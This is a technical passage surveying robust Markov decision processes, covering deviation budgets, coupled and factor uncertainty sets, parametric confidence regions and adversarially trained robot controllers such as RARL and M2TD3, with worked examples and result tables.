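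Suppose an action has a 1% chance of a mishap. An adversary with a radius of 0.1 can raise this to about 8%, and one with a radius of 1 can raise it to about 36%. To make an outcome with nominal probability q certain, the adversary needs a radius of log(1/q), which is 4.6 for the mishap. Because the logarithm grows slowly, a radius of 13.8 is enough even for an event with a probability of one in a million.

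Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, analyse this limit. Let p be the smallest positive transition probability anywhere in the nominal model. Once the radius reaches log(1/p), the adversary can send the system to any reachable successor with certainty, and the robust Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over reachable s′ of V(s′) ].

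The nominal probabilities no longer matter, except that an outcome with probability zero remains impossible. A route with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash is now rated as badly as one on which a crash is certain. The adversary can also choose the worst possible outcome at every step. If a plan has ten steps, each with a 1% chance of a mishap, the policy must allow for ten mishaps in a row, which has a nominal probability of one in 10²⁰.

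The paper also works out how much data a learner needs if it can sample the nominal model in any state. For a very small radius, robust learning takes about as many samples as ordinary learning. For radii between 1 and the limit, the number of samples grows at least in proportion to e raised to the radius. At the limit and beyond, it depends on the number of states and actions and on 1/p, but no longer on how accurate the answer has to be. The learner only has to see each possible successor once there, because how often it occurs doesn't matter.

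### Capping the number of deviations

A smaller radius makes each error milder but still lets all of them occur together. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) instead limits how many errors can occur. Each state has a nominal model and a set of possible deviations, and at most D states may deviate. This limit resembles Bertsimas and Sim's budget for linear programs. Setting D to 0 gives the nominal problem, and setting it to the number of states makes the uncertainty set rectangular again.

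To choose D, suppose the states deviate independently and let A be the sum of their probabilities of deviating. For any small δ, the number of deviating states is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

A + (L/3) × (1 + √(1 + 18A/L)), where L = log(1/δ).

With 100 states that each deviate with probability 2%, A is 2. For 99% confidence, L is 4.6 and the formula gives 8.09, so at most 8 states deviate. The formula is somewhat cautious, since an exact calculation gives 6. With 1,000 such states, the formula gives 35, which is 3.5% of the states rather than 8%.

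The bound requires no information about how large the deviations are but, like Bertsimas and Sim's, it assumes they are independent. If a single cause had a 2% chance of making all 100 states deviate together, a cap of 8 would fail 2% of the time.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Mannor and colleagues solve one version of the problem by counting deviating steps instead of deviating states. The adversary decides at each step whether to deviate, and the decision-maker sees afterwards whether it did. Both then know d, the number of deviations left, so the decision-maker can treat d as part of the state.

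Let vₜ(s, d) be the best guaranteed total from step t onwards, without discounting. For a model m of the current step, let Q(m, d) be the reward under m plus the expected value of vₜ₊₁(s′, d). Then

vₜ(s, d) = max over a of min[ Q(nominal model, d), lowest Q(m, d − 1) over deviations m ].

When d is 0, only the nominal term remains. The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards.

For example, suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 5, and a risky one gives 10 on a normal day and 2 on a bad day. The table shows the best guaranteed total reward.

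| Days left | No bad days left | One bad day left | Every day can be bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 22 | 15 |

When one day remains and the adversary still has its bad day, the safe action is best. When two days remain, the risky action is better. Its total is 2 + 10 = 12 if the adversary uses the bad day at once and 10 + 5 = 15 if it waits. Over three days, a rectangular set leads to the safe action every day and a total of 15. With the cap on bad days, the policy guarantees 22 and totals 25 if no bad day comes.

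The cap requires D + 1 values for each state and step instead of one, so the computing time grows roughly in proportion to D. Mannor and colleagues also extend the method to partial deviations. A deviation that goes half as far uses half a unit of the budget, and the planner divides the budget into small increments to keep the calculation finite.

### A shop that expects a rush every day

Mannor and colleagues tested the cap on a simulated shop that operates for 100 days and can hold 20 items. Each item costs 5 and sells for 50. Holding n items for a day costs 2n², and failing to serve n customers costs 7n². The number of customers on a normal day follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, but occasionally there is a rush of 20.

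The figures below follow from these prices if the shop restocks to the same level every morning. They leave out the last day, when unsold items lose their value.

| Items each morning | Average profit on a normal day | Profit on a rush day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 156 | −450 |
| 15 | −7 | 50 |

Keeping 10 items is best if there are never rushes. Keeping 15 is best if the adversary can choose each day whether there is a rush, because it gives the highest value in the worse of the two cases. But a shop that keeps 15 loses a little money on every normal day, so it does better than a shop that keeps 10 only if rushes come on more than about a quarter of days.

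A policy that assumes a cap on the number of rushes can be cautious until that many have happened, then return to the nominal policy. In 100,000 simulated runs for each of three rush probabilities, a policy whose cap was close to the expected number of rushes earned about as much as the best policy for someone who knew the probability. The nominal policy and the one that allowed for a rush every day both earned less.

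### Whether the adversary acts step by step

The policy can track the budget only if someone notices each deviation. Mannor and colleagues give the example of planning a helicopter's route, where a storm is easy to see. In the shop, the chance of 20 or more customers on a normal day is about 0.35%, so the manager can count every such day as a rush. Over 100 normal days, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 29%. Mannor and colleagues suggest allowing one or two extra deviations to cover these. When a machine becomes slightly less reliable, there is no comparable sign that a deviation has occurred.

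Sometimes the adversary must instead choose the deviating states in advance, and the decision-maker never learns which they are. This would suit a model with some badly estimated states, and it can make the guarantee less pessimistic. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, each state pays 10 normally and 2 if it deviates, and only one deviation is possible. An adversary that acts step by step can make whichever state occurs deviate, so the payoff is always 2. An adversary that commits in advance can choose only one of the two states, so the expected payoff is 6. A safe alternative paying 5 is therefore better than the action only against the step-by-step adversary.

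But Mannor and colleagues proved that the version with commitment is NP-hard, even if each state's model can vary only along a line segment. There are about 186 billion ways to choose 8 states out of 100, and their effects interact, because a deviation in one state changes how often the system reaches the others. If only the rewards are uncertain, this interaction disappears and the problem can be solved in polynomial time, as long as the worst reward within a single state is easy to find.

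A planner who switches to the step-by-step version for convenience also has to choose D again. Under commitment, a badly estimated state counts as one deviation, however often the system returns to it. In the step-by-step version, every visit counts separately, so a cap of 8 would cover only 8 visits to one bad state.

### What the adversary has left

*Robust MDPs with k-rectangular uncertainty* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2016) generalizes the cap. Learning the true models of some states may restrict which models are still possible in the others. An uncertainty set is *k-rectangular* if, for any group of remaining states, what is learned about the other states can lead to at most k different sets of possible models for that group.

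In an ordinary rectangular set, earlier errors don't affect which later ones are possible, so k is 1. With a cap of D, only the number of deviations left matters, and it ranges from 0 to D, so k is at most D + 1. The planner adds this number to the state, as with the budget. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) note in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the resulting policy depends on past errors as well as the current state. If almost every history left a different set of possibilities, k would be too large for the method to help.

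### Why the ordinary recursion ignores coupling

If a coupled set is put straight into the robust Bellman equation, the calculation still converges, but to the worst case over a larger set. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that this is the smallest rectangular set containing the original one. The equation takes the worst case at each state separately, and each state on its own can still reach its worst model. A planner who modelled the links between states would therefore get the same guarantee as one who ignored them, with no sign that anything was wrong.

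The equation gives the correct answer only if a single member of the set can be the worst for every state at once. If there are two states and at most one can deviate, each state's worst model is a deviation, but no member of the set has both. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that among convex, closed and bounded sets, only rectangular ones meet this condition for all possible rewards. Some other sets meet it if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, including some in which a few shared factors drive the errors. But whenever the equation gives the right answer for a coupled set, the rectangular set around it has the same worst case for every policy, so the coupling doesn't improve the guarantee.

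The deviation cap avoids this problem by making d part of the state, so the adversary's options depend only on the current state.

Their result is for discounted rewards. For problems that maximize the average reward per step, *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) also finds that equations of this type typically fail when errors are coupled across states.

### Coupled errors in the rewards

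Coupling is easier to handle when the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, put a single limit α on the combined size of all the reward errors. If size means the square root of the sum of squares, the worst-case return of a policy is

nominal return − α × √(sum of squared visits),

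where the sum runs over all state-action pairs and each visit counts with its discount. The adversary lowers rewards most where the policy goes most often, so the robust policy spreads its visits out.

With γ = 0.9, the discounted visits add up to 10. A policy that keeps using one action in one state has a penalty of 10α, while one that divides its visits evenly between four state-action pairs has a penalty of 5α. If α is 1 and their nominal returns are 100 and 97, their guaranteed returns are 90 and 92, so the second policy is the robust choice. If every reward could fall by 1 independently, both penalties would be 10 and the first policy would have the higher guarantee.

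When every state-action pair has the same independent error range, the penalty is the same for every policy. A state-action rectangular set of this kind therefore makes the guarantee more pessimistic but never changes which policy is chosen, however large the set is.

Gadot and colleagues compared their coupled set with a state-rectangular one when the actual reward errors were correlated in a way the agent did not know. They tested each policy on 1,000 random sets of rewards and averaged the worst 5% of the results. The policy for the coupled set did better and was less sensitive to the choice of radius.

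Improving the action in each state separately does not find this policy, because changing an action also changes the visits and therefore the penalty. They instead adjust the whole policy gradually and prove that this converges to the best one. Halving the remaining error takes about twice as many rounds. Under the corresponding guarantee for uncertain transitions, it takes about 16 times as many, and that guarantee assumes a separate method has already found the worst case for each policy.

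### One ball around all the transition probabilities

When the transitions are uncertain, finding that worst case is NP-hard for general coupled sets, even for a fixed policy. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, look for an exception in balls, which limit the combined size of all the transition errors with one radius. They point out that the smallest rectangular set around such a ball can be much larger. In ten dimensions, for example, a ball fills only 0.25% of the cube around it. The difference in volume does not measure the loss of performance, though, because the adversary only uses the points that harm the policy.

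Their method treats the ball as a collection of rectangular sets, each of which divides the total radius differently among the states and actions. The adversary first picks a division and then solves the easier rectangular problem. The resulting algorithm for evaluating a fixed policy clearly outperformed brute-force search. It assumes that the radius is small enough to keep every probability valid.

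The usual hardness proof requires a set with many separate linear constraints, so it does not apply to a single ball. An efficient algorithm is therefore possible, but this does not prove that one exists for every such problem. Kumar and colleagues call ball-shaped sets "potentially tractable".

### The cost of rectangular sets

Rectangular problems can also be hard to solve. Suilen and Pérez study sets defined by linear inequalities. For state-action rectangular sets, a computer can find the worst case of a fixed policy in polynomial time if the policy always takes the same action in the same state, as at least one optimal policy does. If the discount factor is fixed, finding the best policy also takes polynomial time. If it can be arbitrarily close to 1, nobody knows whether a polynomial algorithm exists. Such an algorithm would also solve *parity games*, a class of two-player games on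 graphs for which researchers have long sought a polynomial algorithm.

For state-rectangular sets, where the best policy may have to randomize, Suilen and Pérez prove only that polynomial memory is enough, which still allows exponential running time. Fast methods do exist for some of these sets. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) studies sets with an error budget in each state and shows that raising the budget lowers the worst-case value in one step of the recursion by at most a fixed multiple of the increase, so setting the budget slightly too high does limited harm in each step.

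Suilen and Pérez also timed two standard methods on state-action rectangular problems that measure how differently two positions in a small grid game behave. With 10,000 states, applying the robust Bellman equation repeatedly took 5,298 seconds. Their version of *policy iteration*, which alternates between evaluating a policy exactly and improving it, took 314 seconds. With 160,000 states, the first method did not finish within two hours and the second ran out of memory.

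## Transition errors that share a cause

Transition errors in different states often share a cause, such as the severity of a disease or the reliability of a radio link. A planner who knows the cause can rule out combinations of errors that this cause could not produce. This sometimes raises the guaranteed performance, but less often than researchers first hoped. A more dependable benefit is that data from one state also reduce the uncertainty about others.

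### One wind, two flights

Suppose a drone must deliver a parcel to an outpost to the east and fly back, and it completes each leg only if the wind is behind it. On each leg, the wind blows from the west with probability p and from the east otherwise, so the outbound leg succeeds with probability p and the return leg with probability 1 − p. Records show only that p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The reward is 100 for a completed round trip and 0 for a failed one, while sending the parcel by road always earns a reward of 20.

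If the two success probabilities can vary separately, both can be 0.4. The drone's worst expected payoff is then 100 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16, so the road is the robust choice. But if the outbound leg succeeds with probability p, the return leg must succeed with probability 1 − p, so both can't be 0.4. The drone's expected payoff is then 100p(1 − p), which is never below 24, and the drone is the robust choice. At the nominal value p = 0.5, the drone earns 25 on average, 5 more than the road.

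The link helps because a wind that is bad for one leg is good for the other. If both legs needed a west wind, the expected payoff would be 100p², and its worst value would be 16 with or without the link.

### Mixtures of a few factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, describe every transition as a mixture of r probability distributions called *factors*. For a patient, one factor might describe how health changes when the disease is mild, and another how it changes when the disease is aggressive. Each combination of health and treatment mixes the factors in known proportions, but the factors themselves are uncertain:

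P(s′ | s, a) = u₁(s, a) w₁(s′) + … + uᵣ(s, a) wᵣ(s′).

The weights u are fixed and add up to 1. Each factor wᵢ can be any distribution in its own uncertainty set, whatever the other factors are. Changing one factor changes every transition that uses it, so the errors in different states are linked.

Goyal and Grand-Clement compute the robust policy by starting from a guess for the value V of each state and repeating two steps:

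1. For each factor, find the version with the lowest expected value of V, and call this value βᵢ.
2. Set V(s) to the highest value, over the actions a, of r(s, a) + γ[ u₁(s, a)β₁ + … + uᵣ(s, a)βᵣ ].

This method provably finds the robust policy in polynomial time, and the policy never needs to randomize. Each round requires one minimization per factor, instead of one for every state and action.

### Choosing a drug dose

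Goyal and Grand-Clement compared a factor set with a state-rectangular one in a healthcare test, fitting eight factors to the nominal transition probabilities. A patient has five possible states of health, plus death, and a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose. Higher doses give lower immediate rewards because the treatment is more invasive. The table gives the results when each probability could be wrong by up to 0.09. A score of 100 is the nominal policy's result without errors.

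| | Factor set | State-rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case of the nominal policy | 35.6 | 31.5 |
| Worst case of the robust policy | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| Robust policy without errors | 92.9 | 89.6 |
| Robust policy, average over random errors with shared factors | 91.3 | 87.3 |
| Robust policy, average over random independent errors | 73.8 | 64.9 |

The policy for the factor set does better on average, even when the random errors are independent. Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that the factor set is less conservative. In a second test, on when to repair a deteriorating machine, the robust policy for the factor set always matched the nominal policy, while the policy for the rectangular set lost 0.7% to 2.2% of the nominal reward.

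But these tests do not isolate the effect of linking the states, because the two sets also limit the total error differently, so neither contains the other. If the rectangular set contained the factor set, its best guarantee could not be higher than the factor set's, but it is 38.7 against 36.6. In the rectangular set, the errors for all three doses in one state can add up to 0.38, and the adversary can put all of this on the dose the doctor prescribes. In the factor set, the errors for any one dose can add up to only 0.22. This difference could explain why the nominal policy has a lower worst case over the rectangular set. It could also explain why the robust policy for that set does so much better than the nominal one, since a doctor who randomizes between doses forces the adversary to divide the 0.38.

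The links cannot be the reason, because the rewards in both tests do not depend on the next state. Grand-Clément and colleagues showed that in this case, linking errors through shared factors does not change any policy's worst case. As the algorithm's first step shows, the worst version of a factor is the one that leads to the least valuable states, and this version is the same for every state and action that uses the factor. The adversary therefore gains nothing from being able to choose a different version in each state. The drone is different because the adversary would prefer a low p on the way out and a high p on the way back.

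We can also see this by treating each factor as an extra state. The system first moves from its current state to a factor, with known probabilities, and then from the factor to the next state, with uncertain ones. The uncertain probabilities vary independently from one factor to another, so the enlarged problem is rectangular.

This does not work if the reward depends on both the current and the next state, because the extra state does not record which state the system came from. The links between states can then affect the guarantee, but the problem becomes much harder to solve. Grand-Clément proves that finding a fixed policy's worst case can be NP-hard even if all states share a single factor.

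### Learning the shared parameters

A shared cause also lets a planner learn more from the same data. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) studies *parametric MDPs*, in which every transition probability is a known formula containing a few unknown parameters. In one example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable satellite channels. Communication succeeds with probability v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the weights v₁ and v₂ are known for each position, and the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but constant over time.

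The usual method counts how often each transition occurs and calculates a separate confidence interval for its probability. Schnitzer and colleagues then keep only the parameter values that satisfy every interval. These values form a *joint confidence region*.

Suppose the success probability is θ₁ at one position, θ₂ at another, and the average of the two at a third. The data give these intervals:

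| Position | Formula | Interval from its own data | Range over the joint region |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | θ₁ | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| Second | θ₂ | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Third | (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.60 |

The third interval means that θ₁ + θ₂ is at most 1.2. Since θ₂ is at least 0.5, θ₁ is at most 0.7, and since θ₁ is at least 0.6, θ₂ is at most 0.6. Data collected at the third position therefore gives information about the first two. The same reasoning can give a useful range for a position the rover has never visited.

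If the formulas are right, the joint region contains the true parameters whenever all the original intervals are correct. Schnitzer and colleagues choose the intervals so that they are all correct with probability at least 1 − δ. A policy's worst-case performance over the region is then a lower bound on its real performance, with the same confidence.

Planning against the joint region itself is NP-hard in general, because the adversary must use the same parameters everywhere. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore use larger rectangular sets that contain it, which keeps the guarantee valid:

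- *Separate parameters* lets the adversary pick new values from the joint region for each state and action. This is the tightest of the three sets, but the computer may have to solve a linear program for every state and action in every round.
- *Tightened intervals* uses the lowest and highest value of each formula over the region, as in the last column of the table. The computer solves two linear programs per formula in advance, and planning is then as fast as with ordinary intervals.
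- *Parameter box* uses only the lowest and highest value of each parameter, which takes fewer linear programs. It ignores links between the parameters, so it can be looser than the original data. In the example, it would allow the third probability to reach 0.65.

They tested these sets on simulated problems, using 100,000 runs of each system and 99.9% confidence. The table shows the lower and upper bounds on the performance of the policy that is optimal in the true system, followed by the computing time in seconds. For the aircraft and the rover, the bounds are probabilities of success. A dash means the calculation did not finish within two hours. The original intervals already pool data from transitions with identical formulas.

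| Problem | Original intervals | Parameter box | Tightened intervals | Separate parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.63–0.92 (688) | 0.55–0.93 (878) | 0.75–0.85 (883) | 0.77–0.84 (4,464) |
| Mars rover | 0–0.88 (2,169) | 0.04–0.92 (2,554) | 0.60–0.64 (2,306) | – |
| Betting game | 17.5–263 (25) | 56.5–65.5 (38) | 56.5–65.5 (53) | 56.5–65.5 (38) |
| Parallel betting | 13–110 (21) | 25.4–31.7 (666) | – | – |

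For the rover, which has about 1.7 million states, the original intervals give no guarantee, while the tightened ones guarantee a success probability of 0.60 and take only 6% more computing time. The tightened intervals fail on the largest version of parallel betting, which has 185,209 different formulas. The parameter box still works there, but on another problem its bounds were far looser than those of the original intervals (16.6 and 5,422, compared with 38.4 and 49.3). Schnitzer and colleagues note that a planner can avoid such loose bounds by intersecting the two sets.

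These gains come from using all the data to narrow the range in each state. None comes from making the adversary use the same parameters in every state, because all the sets in the table are rectangular. The performance lost by allowing different parameters in different states remains unknown for these problems, because measuring it would require solving the NP-hard version.

In another experiment, the planner updated the model as data arrived and used it to choose where to explore next. With the set that had separate parameters, it sometimes reached a given guarantee in about a tenth of the runs it needed with the original intervals.

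### When the formula is wrong

The guarantee depends on the formulas being correct. Suppose the formula for the third position sets reception there equal to the average of θ₁ and θ₂, but reception is actually better than that, and the data there give an interval of 0.70 to 0.75. The planner concludes that θ₁ + θ₂ is at least 1.4, and so that θ₁ is at least 0.7. If θ₁ is really 0.62, the joint region excludes the true system and the guarantee may be too high, even though the separate interval for θ₁, 0.60 to 0.80, contains the true value.

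Schnitzer and colleagues provide a partial test of the formulas. If no parameter values satisfy all the intervals, the joint region is empty. When the formulas are correct, this happens with probability at most δ, which is 0.1% in their experiments. An empty region is therefore strong evidence that a formula is wrong, and the planner can go back to the original intervals.

The test would miss the error in this example because the region is empty only if the third interval starts above 0.75, the highest average that the other two allow. More data would narrow the intervals and could eventually expose the error, but a rarely visited state may never supply enough. The planner could instead allow for errors in the formula. If the third probability can differ from the average by 0.05, the lower limit for θ₁ returns to 0.60, but the third position then no longer helps raise it.

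The experiments do not measure the harm from a wrong formula, because the simulated systems all followed the assumed ones.

### Why efficient confidence sets are not rectangular

Separate intervals can waste information even when the errors have no common cause. Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, give the example of a maximum-likelihood confidence set, which contains every transition model that makes the observed history sufficiently probable. The logarithm of this probability is a sum over the observed transitions, so a model in the set that fits badly in one state has to fit better in the others. With enough data, the set is close to an ellipsoid, which is not rectangular.

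Suppose a planner has estimated one probability in each of 100 states, with independent and roughly normal errors, and wants 95% confidence that the uncertainty set contains all 100 true values. Separate intervals must extend 3.47 standard errors in each direction, while an ellipsoid needs a radius of 11.15 standard errors. If being off by one standard error in any state adds one unit of loss, the worst total loss is 347 units with the intervals and 112 with the ellipsoid. As with the linear program, the ellipsoid gives the larger worst-case loss if only one of the errors matters.

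### Searching for the worst case

Li and colleagues note that finding a fixed policy's worst case over a coupled set is NP-hard in general, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can always get within ε of the answer in time polynomial in log(1/ε). The best they can hope for is time polynomial in 1/ε, so each extra decimal place of accuracy multiplies the running time.

A gradient method searches for the worst case by repeatedly changing the model a little in the direction that harms the policy most, but it can stop at a point that is only locally worst. In the drone example, suppose p can range from 0.4 to 0.65. A search that starts at 0.45 moves down to 0.4 and stops, with an expected payoff of 24. The true worst case is p = 0.65, where the payoff is 22.75. Stopping at a point that is only locally worst makes the guarantee too high, whereas using a larger rectangular set can only make it too low.

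Li and colleagues add random noise to each step, a method called *projected Langevin dynamics*. If a step leaves the uncertainty set, the algorithm moves to the nearest point inside it. The noise lets the search leave p = 0.4 and eventually find 0.65. They prove that with suitable settings and enough steps, the average result comes as close as desired to the true worst case. A single run can still miss it, and the hardness result rules out a search that is fast on every problem. In their numerical experiments, the method escaped local optima that trapped algorithms designed for rectangular sets.

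They also give a noise-free method that finds an approximate worst case. Its error bound grows as the set gets further from rectangular, so the method is most useful when the links between states are weak.

Li and colleagues consider only policies that depend on the current state. When states share an unknown parameter, a policy that also uses past transitions may do better, because those transitions provide evidence about the parameter. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, in which the system has the same unknown probability p of being in the first state at the next step, whichever state it is in now. At each step, the decision-maker bets on whether the system will stay where it is or move. The reward is 0 for a correct bet on staying, 1 for a correct bet on moving, and -1 for a wrong bet.

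Without memory, the best policy bets on staying two-thirds of the time, which loses 1/3 per step on average whatever p is. A better policy does the same for the first two steps but remembers which state the first step led to. From then on, it always bets that the system will go to that state next. Its average loss from the third step onwards is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

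## Simulated robots trained against an adversary

A walking robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so it has too many possible states for the step-by-step calculations used on smaller decision problems. Its policy is usually a neural network that improves by trial and error in a simulator. Researchers often look for the worst case by training a second neural network, the adversary, to make the policy fail. The uncertainty set is then everything the adversary is allowed to do to the simulation.

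A policy trained against an adversary may perform badly because the uncertainty set is too broad or because training went wrong. The earlier methods mostly avoided this ambiguity.

### Forces chosen by a second network

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats errors in a model as extra forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts like a force on the robot's feet that opposes its motion. The paper's method, RARL, therefore lets the adversary push the robot.

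At each step, the policy and the adversary both observe the robot's state and act at the same time. If the policy receives a reward r, the adversary receives −r. Training alternates between the two, improving one while the other stays fixed.

Pinto and colleagues decide where the adversary can push. In their tests, it pushed a one-legged hopper on the foot, a two-legged walker on both feet, and a "half-cheetah", a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, on the torso and both feet. The uncertainty set is structured because it specifies where errors enter, and its radius is the maximum force. They warn that large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task.

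The researchers trained 50 policies for each task and compared the best one from RARL with the best one from ordinary training. With no adversary in the test, RARL scored higher on the half-cheetah (5,444 to 5,093) and the walker (5,854 to 5,418), and slightly lower on the hopper (3,590 to 3,614). Its policies were also more robust to changes in the robot's mass or the friction of the floor.

The gains without an adversary, which appear as a negative price of robustness, mean that ordinary training must have fallen short of the nominal optimum on two of these tasks. No policy can beat that optimum under the nominal model. In experiments like this, a measured price of robustness also includes differences in how well the training worked.

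Researchers still use RARL, for instance in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025). Other versions let the adversary add noise to the policy's actions or periodically take over control, according to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023).

### A pendulum that changes at every step

An adversary can also change the robot's physical parameters, such as its mass. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum with an uncertain mass and rod length. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, the adversary can choose a new mass and length at every step, regardless of the previous ones.

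Suppose the rod is one metre long and the mass at its end is either 1 or 2 kg. The same push from a motor then accelerates the light pendulum twice as much as the heavy one. An adversary that chooses the mass at every step can make the pendulum heavy when the controller needs a strong push and light a moment later, so that the next push goes too far. A controller that guards against this has to push gently, even though a real pendulum's mass doesn't change and its motion would soon reveal whether it was heavy or light.

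Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) developed M2TD3 in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* for parameters that stay fixed throughout an episode (one run of the task). They designed it for cases such as mass-produced robot arms, which differ slightly from each other but hardly change while doing a job.

M2TD3 learns to estimate the value of each action for every possible setting of the parameters. It keeps several candidates for the worst setting, usually five. At each update, it improves the policy against the candidate with the lowest estimated value, and moves that candidate in the direction that harms the policy most. It replaces any candidate that comes too close to another or is rarely the worst with a random one.

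Using several candidates helps because a search from a single starting point can stop at a setting that is only locally worst, as in the drone example. In a task that involved balancing a pole of unknown mass, the worst-case score was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

Tanabe and colleagues tested their method on 19 tasks with one to three uncertain parameters. They evaluated each policy at 10 evenly spaced values of each parameter, in every combination, and recorded its lowest and average scores. They also tested M3DDPG, an earlier method that trains against the worst parameters at every step. For a fairer comparison, they built a version of their method on DDPG, the learning algorithm that M3DDPG uses. This version had a better worst-case score than M3DDPG on 17 of the 19 tasks and a better average on 18. On one half-cheetah task, its worst-case score was 2,240, against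 −130 for M3DDPG, and its average was 3,500, against 1,010. They concluded that M3DDPG was too conservative for these tests because it trains policies for parameter changes within an episode, which did not occur in the tests.

RARL did even worse, but the uncertainty set was not the cause. Tanabe and colleagues adapted it so that its adversary also chose one fixed setting, yet the DDPG version of their method had a better worst-case score on all 19 tasks. They blame RARL's alternating training. Suppose the policy chooses x to maximize

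y² − x² + 4xy,

and the adversary chooses y to minimize it. The solution is x = y = 0. But the policy's best reply to any y is x = 2y, and the adversary's best reply to any x is y = −2x. If y starts at 1, the replies are x = 2, y = −4, x = −8, y = 16 and so on, getting further from the solution each time. Small updates to both sides at once can avoid this. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) also notes that RARL can be unstable even for simple linear systems with quadratic costs.

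### Parameters that drift slowly

Some parameters do change while a robot is working. A rod can stretch or lose mass as it wears. Zouitine and colleagues therefore let the adversary change the parameters during an episode, but only slowly. If ψₜ lists the parameters at step t, then

‖ψₜ₊₁ − ψₜ‖ ≤ L.

If L = 0, the parameters are fixed, as Tanabe and colleagues assumed. If L is as large as the full parameter range, the adversary can choose any parameters in that range at every step.

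An invented example shows when the limit matters. A robot takes 1,000 steps and has a single parameter ψ between 0 and 1. It loses 1 − ψ on odd steps and ψ on even steps. An unrestricted adversary sets ψ to 0 on odd steps and 1 on even steps, so the robot loses 1,000. If ψ is fixed, the robot loses 500 whatever the value of ψ. If ψ can change by at most 0.001 per step, the robot loses at most 1.001 per pair of steps, or 500.5 in total.

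If the robot instead lost ψ on every step, the adversary could set ψ to 1 at the start and keep it there. The loss would be 1,000 for all three sets, so limiting how fast ψ can change would make no difference. As with the shared wind in the drone example, the limit helps only if different parameter values are harmful at different times.

The choices available to the adversary now depend on the previous parameters, so the ordinary robust Bellman equation would ignore the limit. Zouitine and colleagues solve this by adding ψ to the state, much as Mannor and colleagues added the remaining number of deviations. For an agent that does not randomize, the equation becomes

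V(s, ψ) = max over a of min over b of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected value of V(s′, ψ + b) ],

where b is the change in the parameters and has size at most L. The probabilities of the next state s′ are those for the new parameters, ψ + b. Repeating this calculation converges to the best guaranteed total for each state and each starting value of ψ.

### What the agent can see

The resulting policy depends on ψ, but a real robot may have no way to measure its own mass or the friction of the floor. Zouitine and colleagues tried three versions that give the agent different information:

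- *Oracle* gives the agent the current state and the true parameters.
- *Stacked* gives it the current state, the previous state and the previous action. The agent can compare what it did with what happened and get a rough idea of the parameters.
- *Vanilla* gives it only the current state.

The convergence proof covers only the oracle version. An agent that can't see ψ faces a game with hidden information. Its best policy may depend on more of the past than it can use, and the value calculation may never converge.

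For the other two versions, Zouitine and colleagues prove that a policy's robust value cannot change too quickly over time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its change over t steps is at most

t × [ γLₚ/(1 − γ)² + Lᵣ/(1 − γ) ],

where Lₚ and Lᵣ limit how much the transition probabilities and rewards can change in one step. This is a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible total reward is 100. Even if the rewards never change and Lₚ is only 0.0001, the bound grows by 0.99 per step, so after about 100 steps it rules nothing out. It also applies to any given policy and does not show that training will find a good one.

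### Results with drifting and fixed parameters

Zouitine and colleagues applied the drift limit to both RARL and M2TD3 and tested the modified methods on five simulated robots, which were a half-cheetah, a hopper, a walker, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid that has to stand up. Each robot had three uncertain parameters, such as the friction of the floor and the mass of the torso. They rescaled each parameter to between 0 and 1 and set the drift limit L to 0.001. An episode has 1,000 steps, so a parameter could cross its whole range once but could not jump back and forth.

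They compared these methods with the original RARL and M2TD3, with ordinary training by the TD3 algorithm, and with *domain randomization*, which draws random parameters for each training episode and has no adversary. The table gives average scores over the five robots and ten training runs. A score of 0 matches TD3, and a score of 1 matches M2TD3. For the drift column, they trained a new slow-moving adversary against each finished policy. For the other two columns, they tested each policy on 1,000 fixed combinations of parameters.

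| Training method | Worst drift | Worst fixed parameters | Average over fixed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| RARL with drift limit, vanilla | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| RARL with drift limit, stacked | 1.78 | 0.92 | 1.81 |
| RARL with drift limit, oracle | 2.54 | 0.86 | 2.66 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
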